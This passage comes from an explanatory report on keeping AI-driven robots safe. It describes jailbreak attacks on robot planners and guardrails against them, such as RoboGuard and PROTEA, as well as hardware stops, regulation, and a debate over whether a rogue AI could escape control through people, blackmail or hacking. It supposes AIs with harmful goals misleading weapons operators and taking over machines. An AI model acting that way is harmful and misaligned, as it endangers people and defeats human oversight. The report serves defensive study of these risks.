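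RoboGuard updates its constraints as the robot maps its surroundings. In one physical trial, the researchers told a Jackal robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and stopped it from approaching.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks from 92% to about 2%, or about 5% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings. On the physical robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, although 35 attacks are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 8%. With RoboGuard running, the robot still completed all its safe tasks. Each check used one call to the language model and about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

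These results depend on an accurate map and sensible constraints. If the robot's camera misses a person, RoboGuard can't write a rule about them. When the second model wrote constraints without reasoning first, successful attacks rose from about 4% to 13%.

### Outside tests of RoboGuard

RoboGuard did less well when other researchers tested it. In Wang and colleagues' simulated home, attacks still caused the intended harm 24% of the time, half the rate without protection, and tasks took 2.8 times as long. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. The Pennsylvania tests mostly concerned where a robot went and what it inspected, which are easy to express as constraints. The simulated home included fires, electric shocks and poisoning, which are harder to express that way because, for example, it is hard to list in advance every object that should not go in a microwave.

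In Yeke and colleagues' test, RoboGuard made no difference to harmless-sounding requests on any of the six image sets. It was more useful against RoboPAIR, whose success rate on one set fell from 81% to 31%. The researchers noticed that the software sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translated an instruction into robot commands, so RoboGuard had nothing to flag. They also had to adapt RoboGuard to still images, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

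### PROTEA and the problem of false alarms

The Binghamton team's PROTEA needs no formal rules. It uses a language model to judge whether a plan is harmful. It first removes all objects the plan does not involve from the scene description, then goes through the plan one step at a time and records what has changed. When the robot serves the coffee, the record should still show that the cup contains bleach.

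To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into copies of 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. When the models judged a whole plan at once, Grok-3-mini caught the most harmful plans (96%) and Phi-4 caught the fewest (51%). PROTEA helped Phi-4 and other weak models considerably, even with the hardest plans.

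With Grok-3-mini, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as before, but the share of its warnings that were false alarms rose from 7% to 31%. Judging each step separately led the model to flag ordinary actions, such as walking towards a bin. Checking an average plan required 22 to 26 model calls, which cost less than a cent in total but took between 25 seconds and more than three minutes, depending on the model. That delay would be acceptable before a chore such as laundry, but too long for a robot moving through a crowd.

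Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails. The most protective, RoboSafe, cut the rate of harm from 48% to about 6%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, so many false alarms that an owner would soon switch it off.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance, because most instructions are harmless. One version of a guardrail called Llama Guard blocked 60% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless instructions. If 10 of every 10,000 instructions were attacks, it would block 6 of them along with about 270 harmless instructions, so about 98% of its warnings would be false. A person who had to approve each blocked instruction might stop reading the warnings.

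Giving a guardrail more information about the scene can make it worse at catching attacks, even though the danger depends on the scene. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard missed 40% of attacks when it was given only text and 54% when it was also given the robot's camera image. They suggest that the model treats a picture of an ordinary kitchen as a sign of safety and gives less weight to the suspicious instruction. RoboGuard's map may avoid this problem because it lists what is in the room without including the camera image.

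### Robots that produce no readable plan

RoboGuard and PROTEA both check a list of named steps, such as "pick up the cup". A vision-language-action model may produce only gripper positions, which leaves them no list to check. *JailWAM* (2026) makes a similar point about another type of robot model, in which a harmful prompt can directly affect the robot's movement. Ravichandran and colleagues write that vision-language-action models will need their own guardrails.

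These models may also be less likely to refuse because they learn how to move by training on recordings of robots doing tasks, and presumably few of those recordings show a robot refusing.

One alternative is to check the movement itself. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) mentions a system that keeps a vision-language-action model from hitting things by means of *control barrier functions*. These limit how fast a robot may approach a boundary. If a robot is at distance *d* from a person and must never come closer than *m*, a simple version requires

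approach speed ≤ k × (d − m)

If *k* is 2 per second and the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 0.75 metres away. At 0.5 metres it has to stop. The calculation is quick and does not depend on the model's intent.

But a robot limited in this way could still serve the bleach, because the rule limits how close it gets, not what it serves. It would also need an exception to come close enough to hand anyone a drink. Checking movement therefore covers action safety, but most of decision safety needs other safeguards.

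Some robots have both kinds of model, with a planner that passes short instructions to a vision-language-action model. A guardrail could check those instructions, but it could not check whether the second model followed them. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yeke and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, so it is unclear how much protection such a guardrail would give.

### Whether stronger models would do better

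None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which people are already connecting to robot arms. The newest models in Yeke and colleagues' test included small, cheap ones such as GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the other results come from models that are now at least a generation old.

A stronger model may be better at noticing that "there" refers to a cot, and it should be better at keeping track of a cup over twenty steps, but size alone is not enough. In the Binghamton tests, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI designed to be small and cheap, caught 94% of harmful plans when it judged each plan as a whole, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caught 79%. Altaweel and colleagues suspect that safety training and practice in step-by-step reasoning explain the difference.

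A stronger model would also be better at carrying out the harmful requests it accepted. Suppose improved refusals cut the share of attacks that get through in the simulated home from 74% to 40%, while the robot's task success rate rises from 65% to 95%. The rate of harm would fall only from 48% to 38%. These improvements are hypothetical, but they show that refusals have to improve faster than skill for the robot to become much safer.

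Better models could also improve the guardrails, since RoboGuard and PROTEA both rely on a language model's judgement. In the Pennsylvania tests of RoboGuard, GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the constraints on them. This worked against a malicious user because the copy writing the constraints never received the user's request. The setup would be less reassuring if the danger came from the model itself, because both copies could share a blind spot or an unwanted aim.

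## Devices and rules that limit a machine whatever its software decides

RoboGuard and PROTEA depend on a language model to recognise danger, whereas a fuse melts at a certain current whatever command produced that current. *Downstream control* means placing safety measures on the machines, materials and facilities an AI could use, rather than on the AI model. Most of these measures are older than modern AI, and engineers developed many of them to protect people from faulty machines and careless operators. How well they work against an intruder, or an AI with harmful aims, depends largely on whether software can switch them off.

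### Limits on force and speed

A robot arm with a weak motor can't crush a hand, whatever its software does. Designers can also fit a clutch that slips above a certain force, or gears that keep a joint slow. A limit set only in the robot's program gives less protection, because anyone who can change the program can change the limit.

For robots that work beside people, engineers use ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). As Feng and colleagues explain, it lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A simple model of a collision turns a force limit into a speed limit. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, and the force must stay below *F*, the robot's speed must stay below

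F / √(k × μ), where μ = mM / (m + M)

Here *m* is the moving mass of the robot and *M* is the mass of the body part. For a blow to the chest, the force limit is roughly 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and *M* is 40 kilograms. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving parts could then travel at up to about 0.8 metres a second. A 41-kilogram humanoid that hit someone with its whole weight would have to stay below 0.4 metres a second, much slower than a normal walk.

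A humanoid that slow would be of little use in most jobs, so makers have a commercial reason to allow higher speeds. Force limits also don't remove the danger from what a robot is holding, such as a knife or a cup of bleach.

### Interlocks

A microwave oven's door has an interlock. Opening the door moves switches that cut the current to the part that produces the microwaves, and no setting on the control panel can override them.

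The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows what can go wrong without interlocks. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware that stopped the beam from firing when the machine was set up unsafely. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that one of the Therac-25's software errors was also in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses.

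An interlock protects only against dangers its designers foresaw, and workers sometimes tape down a switch to save time. Many plants have replaced simple switches with programmable safety controllers, which an intruder may be able to reprogram. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

### Emergency stops

The standard EN 60204-1 divides stops into three categories. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a Category 2 stop leaves the power on. The standard allows only Categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

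Cutting the power works well for a factory arm, because springs can clamp its brakes shut when the current stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard Siemens design in which two *contactors*, heavy-duty electrical switches, disconnect the motors. The calculated rate of dangerous failures for the whole system, from stop button to contactors, is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 15,000 years of continuous use.

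A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, but safety standards treat a machine without power as harmless. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*. They built a test area of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes. A *light curtain*, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. When something broke a beam, a safety controller sent a radio message to the robot's own computer, which instructed the walking software to stop the robot and keep it standing still.

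The researchers cut the connection in 12 tests, and each time the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Assuming a normal radio delay, they put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. If the system waits the full 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, the total is almost 1.3 seconds, the same as in the slowest test.

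A slow stop means that people have to stay further away. Another standard, ISO 13855, sets the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard at

S = K × T + C

*K* is a person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second, *T* is the response time, and *C* allows for an arm reaching through the beams. With a response time of 1.1 seconds, the distance is at least 1.76 metres, more than the width of the test area. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds to the distance. An arm that stopped in 0.2 seconds would need only about 32 centimetres.

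### A humanoid with a compromised main computer

Suppose an attacker controls the main computer of a 41-kilogram humanoid, as Laflamme did with the computer that handles movement in the G1 EDU. The robot is walking towards a worker at 1 metre a second, and the worker presses a stop button when it is three metres away.

With a software stop, the button sends a message to the main computer. If that computer were working properly, the robot would halt after about 1.1 metres. But the attacker's program ignores the message, and the robot reaches the worker in three seconds. The sensors and safety controller outside the robot can't stop it, however reliable they are, because they can only send a request to the same computer. The automatic stop after a lost connection would fail too if it ran on that computer, as it did in the Siemens test.

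In an independently wired stop, the button has its own radio link to a contactor between the battery and the motors. The main computer isn't connected to this circuit, so it can't close the contactor again once the button has opened it. The robot loses power almost at once and falls. If it is 1.3 metres tall, it lands well short of the worker.

Anyone standing next to it would be less fortunate. With its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, the falling robot releases up to

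41 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 280 joules

A 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost three metres would hit the floor with the same energy. The fall would be worse if the robot were at the top of a staircase or carrying a pan of hot oil. The wired stop is clearly better for the worker three metres away, but neither stop is safe for a patient whom the robot is lifting out of bed.

A third design would give the robot a separate safety computer that could take over the motors and make the robot kneel. A hardware timer would then cut the power after, say, two seconds, even if the robot had not finished kneeling. Ding and colleagues list safety-rated onboard computing as future work.

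Even a separate safety computer could not always prevent a fall. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, call a robot's state *stoppable* if

P(stable stance within the time limit, with no fall or collision) ≥ α

where α is the confidence that the designer requires. They simulated emergency stops from many states, used the results to train a neural network to estimate this probability, and then ran it on a real G1. The network can trigger a stop early, before the robot enters a state from which it would probably fall. A higher α means fewer falls but more interruptions to the robot's work.

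Sun and colleagues considered only states that come up while the robot does a known task in a known place, but an attacker could put the robot in other states. A compromised main computer could make the robot run, or lean so far forward that any stop would end in a fall. The safety computer would also need its own balance sensors, because the attacker could otherwise feed it false readings.

### Manual control and separation from the internet

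*Manual override* lets a person operate the equipment directly. Ukraine's electricity workers used it to close circuit breakers by hand. It can undo an attack that the other safeguards failed to prevent, if the machinery still works.

A manual override has to bypass the computer. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked had a brake pedal, but they could still disable the brakes. An override also needs trained people near the machine, and companies that automate a site often remove both the people and the hand controls.

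An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a machine and the outside world. It prevents attackers, including an AI running on a distant server, from sending the machine commands over the internet. Some sites use a *data diode*, which provides less complete separation. It has a light transmitter at the site's end of an optical cable and only a receiver at the other end, so measurements can leave the site but commands can't come back through the cable.

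Air gaps fail when people carry something across them, as at Natanz, or when a contractor installs a modem and forgets about it. Some robots also can't work behind an air gap. ZHAW could run its humanoid offline, but a robot that depends on a model as large as GPT-6 Astra needs a connection to a data centre. The robots with the most capable AI are therefore among the hardest to isolate.

### Signed software updates

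A *signed update* carries proof that it came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the new software and encodes it with a secret key to make a signature. The robot computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed even one character of the software, the check fails and the robot rejects the update. This would block the kind of fake update CISA warned about with the Ecovacs vacuums.

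The signature shows where the software came from, but not whether it is safe. In 2020, intruders at the American software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code before the company signed an update, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Anyone who stole the secret key could sign anything. An attacker might also send a genuine old version with a known flaw, so carefully designed devices block any version older than the one already installed.

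Signing would not have prevented the Shark or Yarbo hijackings either, because the attackers sent commands through the makers' own cloud services and did not need to install new software.

### Human authorisation for weapons

A weapon can have a lock that only a person can open. Many American nuclear weapons contain *permissive action links*, locks that prevent arming without the right code, and launch crews work in pairs so that nobody can act alone. A drone's equivalent is usually just the radio link through which the operator gives the order, and jamming can cut that link.

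The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

Authorisation is useful only if the person giving it has good information and is willing to refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A less sceptical officer might have reported an attack. An AI that controlled the warning data could mislead the people with the final say without needing access to the launch system.

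In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers warning data as well as the launch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment. Russia joined neither statement, and neither provides for inspections.

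### Screening orders for DNA

Downstream control can also apply to materials. Someone who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins and checks who the customer is. If there is a close match, an expert reviews the order and may refuse it. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI designed the sequence or placed the order.

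Each DNA supplier normally sees only its own orders, so it may miss a suspicious pattern spread over several suppliers. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, which bypasses the suppliers' screening unless the machine does its own.

Screening software may also miss a sequence that looks unfamiliar but has a dangerous function. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to flag them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten toxins most likely to work. The team tested this on computers and did not make the toxins.

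Legal requirements are patchy. Under a 2024 American framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen as part of its draft Biotech Act.

### Rules written for accidents

Engineers distinguish *safety*, which concerns random faults and unintended hazards, from *security*, which concerns deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and that in a robot an accident and an attack can have the same result. The same collision can happen because someone aims a laser at the robot's distance sensor or because the sensor picks up an unlucky reflection.

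The calculations behind a safety rating may not hold against an attacker, however. Suppose a machine has two separate stop circuits, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But an attacker who finds a flaw that both circuits share can disable them together whenever he chooses. The Siemens stop's figure of one dangerous failure in 15,000 years covers worn contacts and faulty electronics, not attacks.

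Most robot standards began as protection against accidents. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers risk assessment, stopping and safe design, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added some cybersecurity requirements. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

None of them solves the problem of humanoids falling. Perlo and colleagues report that ISO announced in May 2025 that it planned a humanoid standard. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that there was still no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids. They could use established methods to assess the sensors and controller around their G1 humanoid, but not the robot's own response to a stop command.

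### European rules that assume an attacker

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It still aims to prevent accidents, but it also requires makers to protect safety-critical software against "accidental or intentional corruption". Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The machine must also record changes to its software, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone gives a stop command.

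This wording may not cover every attack by an AI. An AI might find a flaw that no human expert had thought of, and a court would have to decide whether the attack was reasonably foreseeable. The AI model inside the robot isn't obviously a third party, either. A separate clause bars machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". Those limits are easier to define for a welding robot than for a humanoid marketed as able to do any household chore.

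The regulation also requires the maker to ensure that the energy supply to the actuators is cut off after a normal stop. This is awkward for humanoids, because a standing robot would have to sit or kneel first. The regulation permits a stop with the power on where operation requires it, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Ding and colleagues' robot would need something like this exception, but the monitoring would depend on the computer that an attacker might control.

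In January 2026, manufacturers asked the Commission in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) to postpone key cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027. They argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant technical standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the request. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, still gave January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect.

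The date industry asked for is when the main duties of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act begin. The law covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, including robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Makers will have to design them securely, provide security updates and give researchers a way to report flaws. Hypershell could not lawfully refuse such reports about a new product sold in the EU.

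The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. A Council of the EU document describes when the national team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries, for example if it can't keep the information confidential. The 24-hour rule does not apply when a researcher privately reports a flaw that nobody has exploited, so SharkNinja's four-month delay would not by itself have broken it.

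Connected cars have had such rules for longer. United Nations Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

### American restrictions on foreign machines

The United States has concentrated on where machines come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs. It also banned new foreign-made power inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current in solar installations and elsewhere. *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FCC did this by adding them to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers a security risk. New equipment on the list can't get the approval that radio devices need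 before they can be imported or sold.

The FCC cited cybersecurity and supply chain vulnerability as reasons for the US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots. China makes about 85% of the world's humanoids, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026). An analyst at the research firm Morningstar told Chan that the ban also protects American developers from price competition.

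The FCC added new foreign-made drones to the same list in December 2025. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans connected cars whose communication or self-driving software has certain links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule extends the ban to communication hardware with model year 2030.

These rules do assume an adversary, a foreign government that could order a manufacturer to misuse its access. The concern is reasonable because whoever runs a robot's cloud service can send it commands without hacking anything. But a ban based on origin does not make the remaining machines harder to hijack. Ghost Robotics is an American company, and the published flaws in its Vision 60 would be just as useful to an intruder. The FCC's chairman also said the ban applies to "new versions", so it does not cover the Unitree robots already in American laboratories and warehouses.

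### Gaps in the law

In 2025 Perlo and colleagues compared American, EU and British rules for civilian robots, self-driving cars and AI agents with the risks of embodied AI. They found that the rules gave the most coverage to physical harm and loss of privacy, and very little to lost jobs or concentrated power. Even the rules on physical harm mostly dealt with cars, drones and machines with a fixed task.

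One gap they identified was in certification, the process of checking a robot before it goes on sale. A car mostly stays on roads, but a general-purpose robot might go into homes, shops and schools. Laboratories that test locks and materials are poorly equipped to judge its decisions. The EU has partly closed this gap on paper. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of certain AI systems that perform safety functions, although, according to ETUC, industry groups asked to postpone this requirement until at least two years after official guidance is complete. The American import bans don't involve testing whether a robot is safe.

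Perlo and colleagues also complained that the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act overlapped confusingly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has addressed much of this overlap since 27 July 2026. It moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, but the Commission still has to write them, and they need not apply until 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, the general machinery requirements apply from January 2027, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI systems comply. According to Northern Ireland Assembly papers, the Machinery Regulation and this amendment also apply in Northern Ireland.

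The Omnibus may have opened a smaller gap. Its preamble says an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and that assistance and convenience don't count. The maker of a household robot could argue that the language model planning its chores is for convenience, even though that model decides where to put a boiling kettle. The robot's collision sensor would then face stricter rules than the planner.

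Another gap concerned monitoring after sale. Perlo and colleagues wanted robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. They also objected that the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep safety data for a year while the AI Act requires at least six months, but keeping the data for a year satisfies both. Their stronger objection was to the rule that it must be possible "at all times to correct" a machine. It remains unclear who should correct a robot that acts by itself, and whether a later software update would be enough.

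They also called for tests of whether robots resist jailbreaks and stay within their intended uses. Researchers have since built such tests, including RoboJailBench, but none of the rules described here requires a robot to pass one.

*Liability*, the question of who pays when a robot injures someone, has changed more. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company responsible for how a car drives itself. German law still treats the person in the car as the driver at lower levels of automation, but holds the vehicle's keeper strictly liable at higher ones. Perlo and colleagues pointed out that household robots had no comparable arrangement, and that the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the supplier of the AI model, a company that updated it or the person who gave the last instruction.

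A revised EU Product Liability Directive closes part of that gap for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for failing to supply a security update. An injured person can therefore seek compensation from the supplier of a defective AI model as well as the company that built the robot. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain. If an attacker has erased a compromised robot's records, little evidence may remain.

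## Whether controlling machines is easier than controlling AI

Most robot law deals with accidents, and even the newer rules on hacking were not written with a hostile AI in mind. Timothy B. Lee nevertheless thinks people should concentrate their defences in the physical world. Most AI safety research instead focuses on *alignment*, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

In Understanding AI, Lee calls his position "physicalism" and the one he opposes "singularism". Singularists, as he describes them, expect the first superintelligent AI to take over the world before anyone can build a second. In their view, humanity's future then depends on how that one AI treats people. Lee expects no sudden takeover, so he foresees billions of intelligent AIs with different abilities and goals.

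1. Some AIs will have harmful goals, whatever developers do.
2. An AI can do great damage only through physical assets such as factories, power stations, weapons and robots.
3. People control those assets now.
4. Keeping control of them, and automating with care, is easier than preventing every harmful AI from existing.
5. Therefore society should put its main effort into securing the physical world.

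The claim that some harmful AIs will exist has good support. Lee compares them to the criminals in every human society and expects terrorists, foreign governments and bored teenagers to make some of them. Better alignment would not help with those AIs, because they would be doing what their makers wanted. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers release models without safeguards to preserve the models' quality. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from others, especially *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and thieves might steal the rest.

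The claim about physical assets is true only if "assets" includes people who do what an AI asks, and people can't be secured with locks the way machines can.

Lee's claim that controlling machines is easier than controlling AI compares unequal tasks. Lee compares *reducing* the harm that AIs do with preventing *every* rogue AI, which is bound to look harder. A supporter of alignment could equally say that making most AIs safe is easier than securing every valve, robot and laboratory on Earth. A fairer comparison would measure how much danger the same effort removes when applied to machines and when applied to AI.

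### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on AI's lack of a body. They argue that an AI model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. The criminal might use AI to read social media profiles, find employees of a large company and write each a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and the model that writes the message can't distinguish fraud from marketing. Similarly, an instruction telling a robot to put a knife "there" doesn't show whether the action would be harmful.

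A developer could give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data. But this would break the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and it would give thieves something new to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. The main defences against phishing are email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which defenders have improved over decades of dealing with human criminals. For biological weapons, the main defences are controls on buying materials and equipment.

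Narayanan and Kapoor consider it speculative that an AI would cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims, but they expect the same defences to help if one did. They recommend *resilience*, which they define, following two legal scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This includes recovering from harm as well as preventing it. For example, a working generator makes a hospital more resilient to an attack on the grid, even though it doesn't stop the attack.

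In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of the internet. Computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at repairing them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this process was painful and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at real risk.

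The early internet is an encouraging precedent for defending against cyberattacks in general, but less so for preventing mass catastrophe. Its defenders learned from hundreds of failures, nearly all of which they could repair, but they would not get hundreds of chances with a contagious biological virus. Developers can also patch a browser overnight, while a waterworks may run on a controller that nobody has updated for twenty years.

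Alignment still has a place in this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe it as one part of a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience the most neglected part. But they differ from Lee, who would consider limiting the number of self-driving cars. They say these cars are safer than human drivers, and they cite resistance to them as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake. One can therefore accept the case for resilience and still reject limits on robots.

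### If the AI uses people instead of machines

Readers of Lee's article objected that an AI shut out of machinery could still hire or blackmail people. One argued in the comments on Understanding AI that a law against AIs spending money would face enormous economic pressure and would not stop blackmail. Another gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers follow a computer's packing instructions. An AI that took over the computer could send any product anywhere without the workers noticing.

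Lee replied by imagining an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its factory workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make many small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

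This is a good answer to an AI that needs an army. Locks on robots and power stations don't help against an AI that needs only a few small jobs done, such as ordering some DNA and mixing it in an existing laboratory. The resilience proposals do help. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders, records of who has access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps by trying to get past these controls. Such measures work whether or not the person helping the AI knows what the order is for. Lee's proposal is stronger if it covers scarce materials as well as machines.

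### If the AI is cleverer than the defenders

An AI much more capable than people may find flaws in locks that people designed and think are secure. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest danger rating in its own framework, in one of its models. The worry became more concrete with the AI Security Institute's December results, in which two OpenAI models repeatedly broke into a hardened network.

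Lee answered a version of this objection in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare fighting a superintelligent AI to playing chess against a computer. Lee replies that chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. It would also have to act on incomplete information and test its plans by experiment, which takes time however intelligent it is.

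Lee's other reply is that the defenders can use AI too. Someone who plays the moves recommended by a copy of the best chess program has about an even chance against that program. Lee expects rival companies to match any leading model within months, so he focuses on whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best.

The advice is useful only if the AI giving it is trustworthy. In the same review, Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people won't be able to design AIs that predictably follow instructions. If he is right, the second-best AI may also have unwanted aims, so a defence that relies on it still depends on alignment. Lee answers that prompts and further training can give copies of a model different goals, so that some copies will help even if another has gone rogue. That is plausible when one copy fails by itself, but much less reassuring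 if every leading model has the same fault because their makers trained them in similar ways.

Air gaps and hand-operated switches depend less on anyone's cleverness than software defences do. To get past them, an AI would have to find a person to help, and a more capable AI would probably be better at that. Greater capability should therefore weaken hardware defences too, but more slowly than software ones.

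### Many owners and few developers

Lee's proposal involves millions of machines. If owners secured 99% of the 5 million industrial robots that IFR counted in 2025, 50,000 would remain open to attack, not counting pumps, cars, vacuum cleaners and laboratories. Many owners are careless, and some makers don't accept reports of security flaws. By contrast, the most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies.

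Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to work at that narrower end. They want governments to track AI chips as they track uranium, and to guard against the theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also want AI companies to detect and block malicious users. They point out that much of the world's AI chip production is in Taiwan, which makes chips easier to track than most goods.

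Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a single chokepoint is easily broken. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Restrictions on leading companies would therefore gain a few months, and one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo them. Controls on chips might achieve somewhat more than this suggests, because someone who downloads a dangerous model still needs a data centre to run a million copies of it.

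Having few developers to watch also helps only if those developers, or their regulators, check the models for danger. Bilge cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached a dangerous threshold, shortly after the company's announcement about hacking.

Robots also have chokepoints, because they have far fewer makers than owners. SharkNinja protected all its vacuums by repairing one cloud service. AGIBOT and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in 2025, so a rule for a few manufacturers could cover most humanoids. Power stations and waterworks are harder to secure, since each site has its own mixture of old equipment that someone has to inspect in person.

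Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires many more people to act than restrictions on AI companies do. This weakens Lee's claim that controlling machines is easier than controlling AI. Legislators must pass laws and provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of local bodies must use the help. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the American federal government is not well known for doing such tasks competently. Restricting a few companies is simpler, because the president can do much of it alone and the burden falls on the businesses creating the risk. Securing a waterworks may therefore not happen, even if it is technically easier than aligning an AI.

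### The pressure to automate

A government that wanted to keep people in charge of machinery would be competing with others that did not. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and its latest five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). A factory that keeps human operators for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

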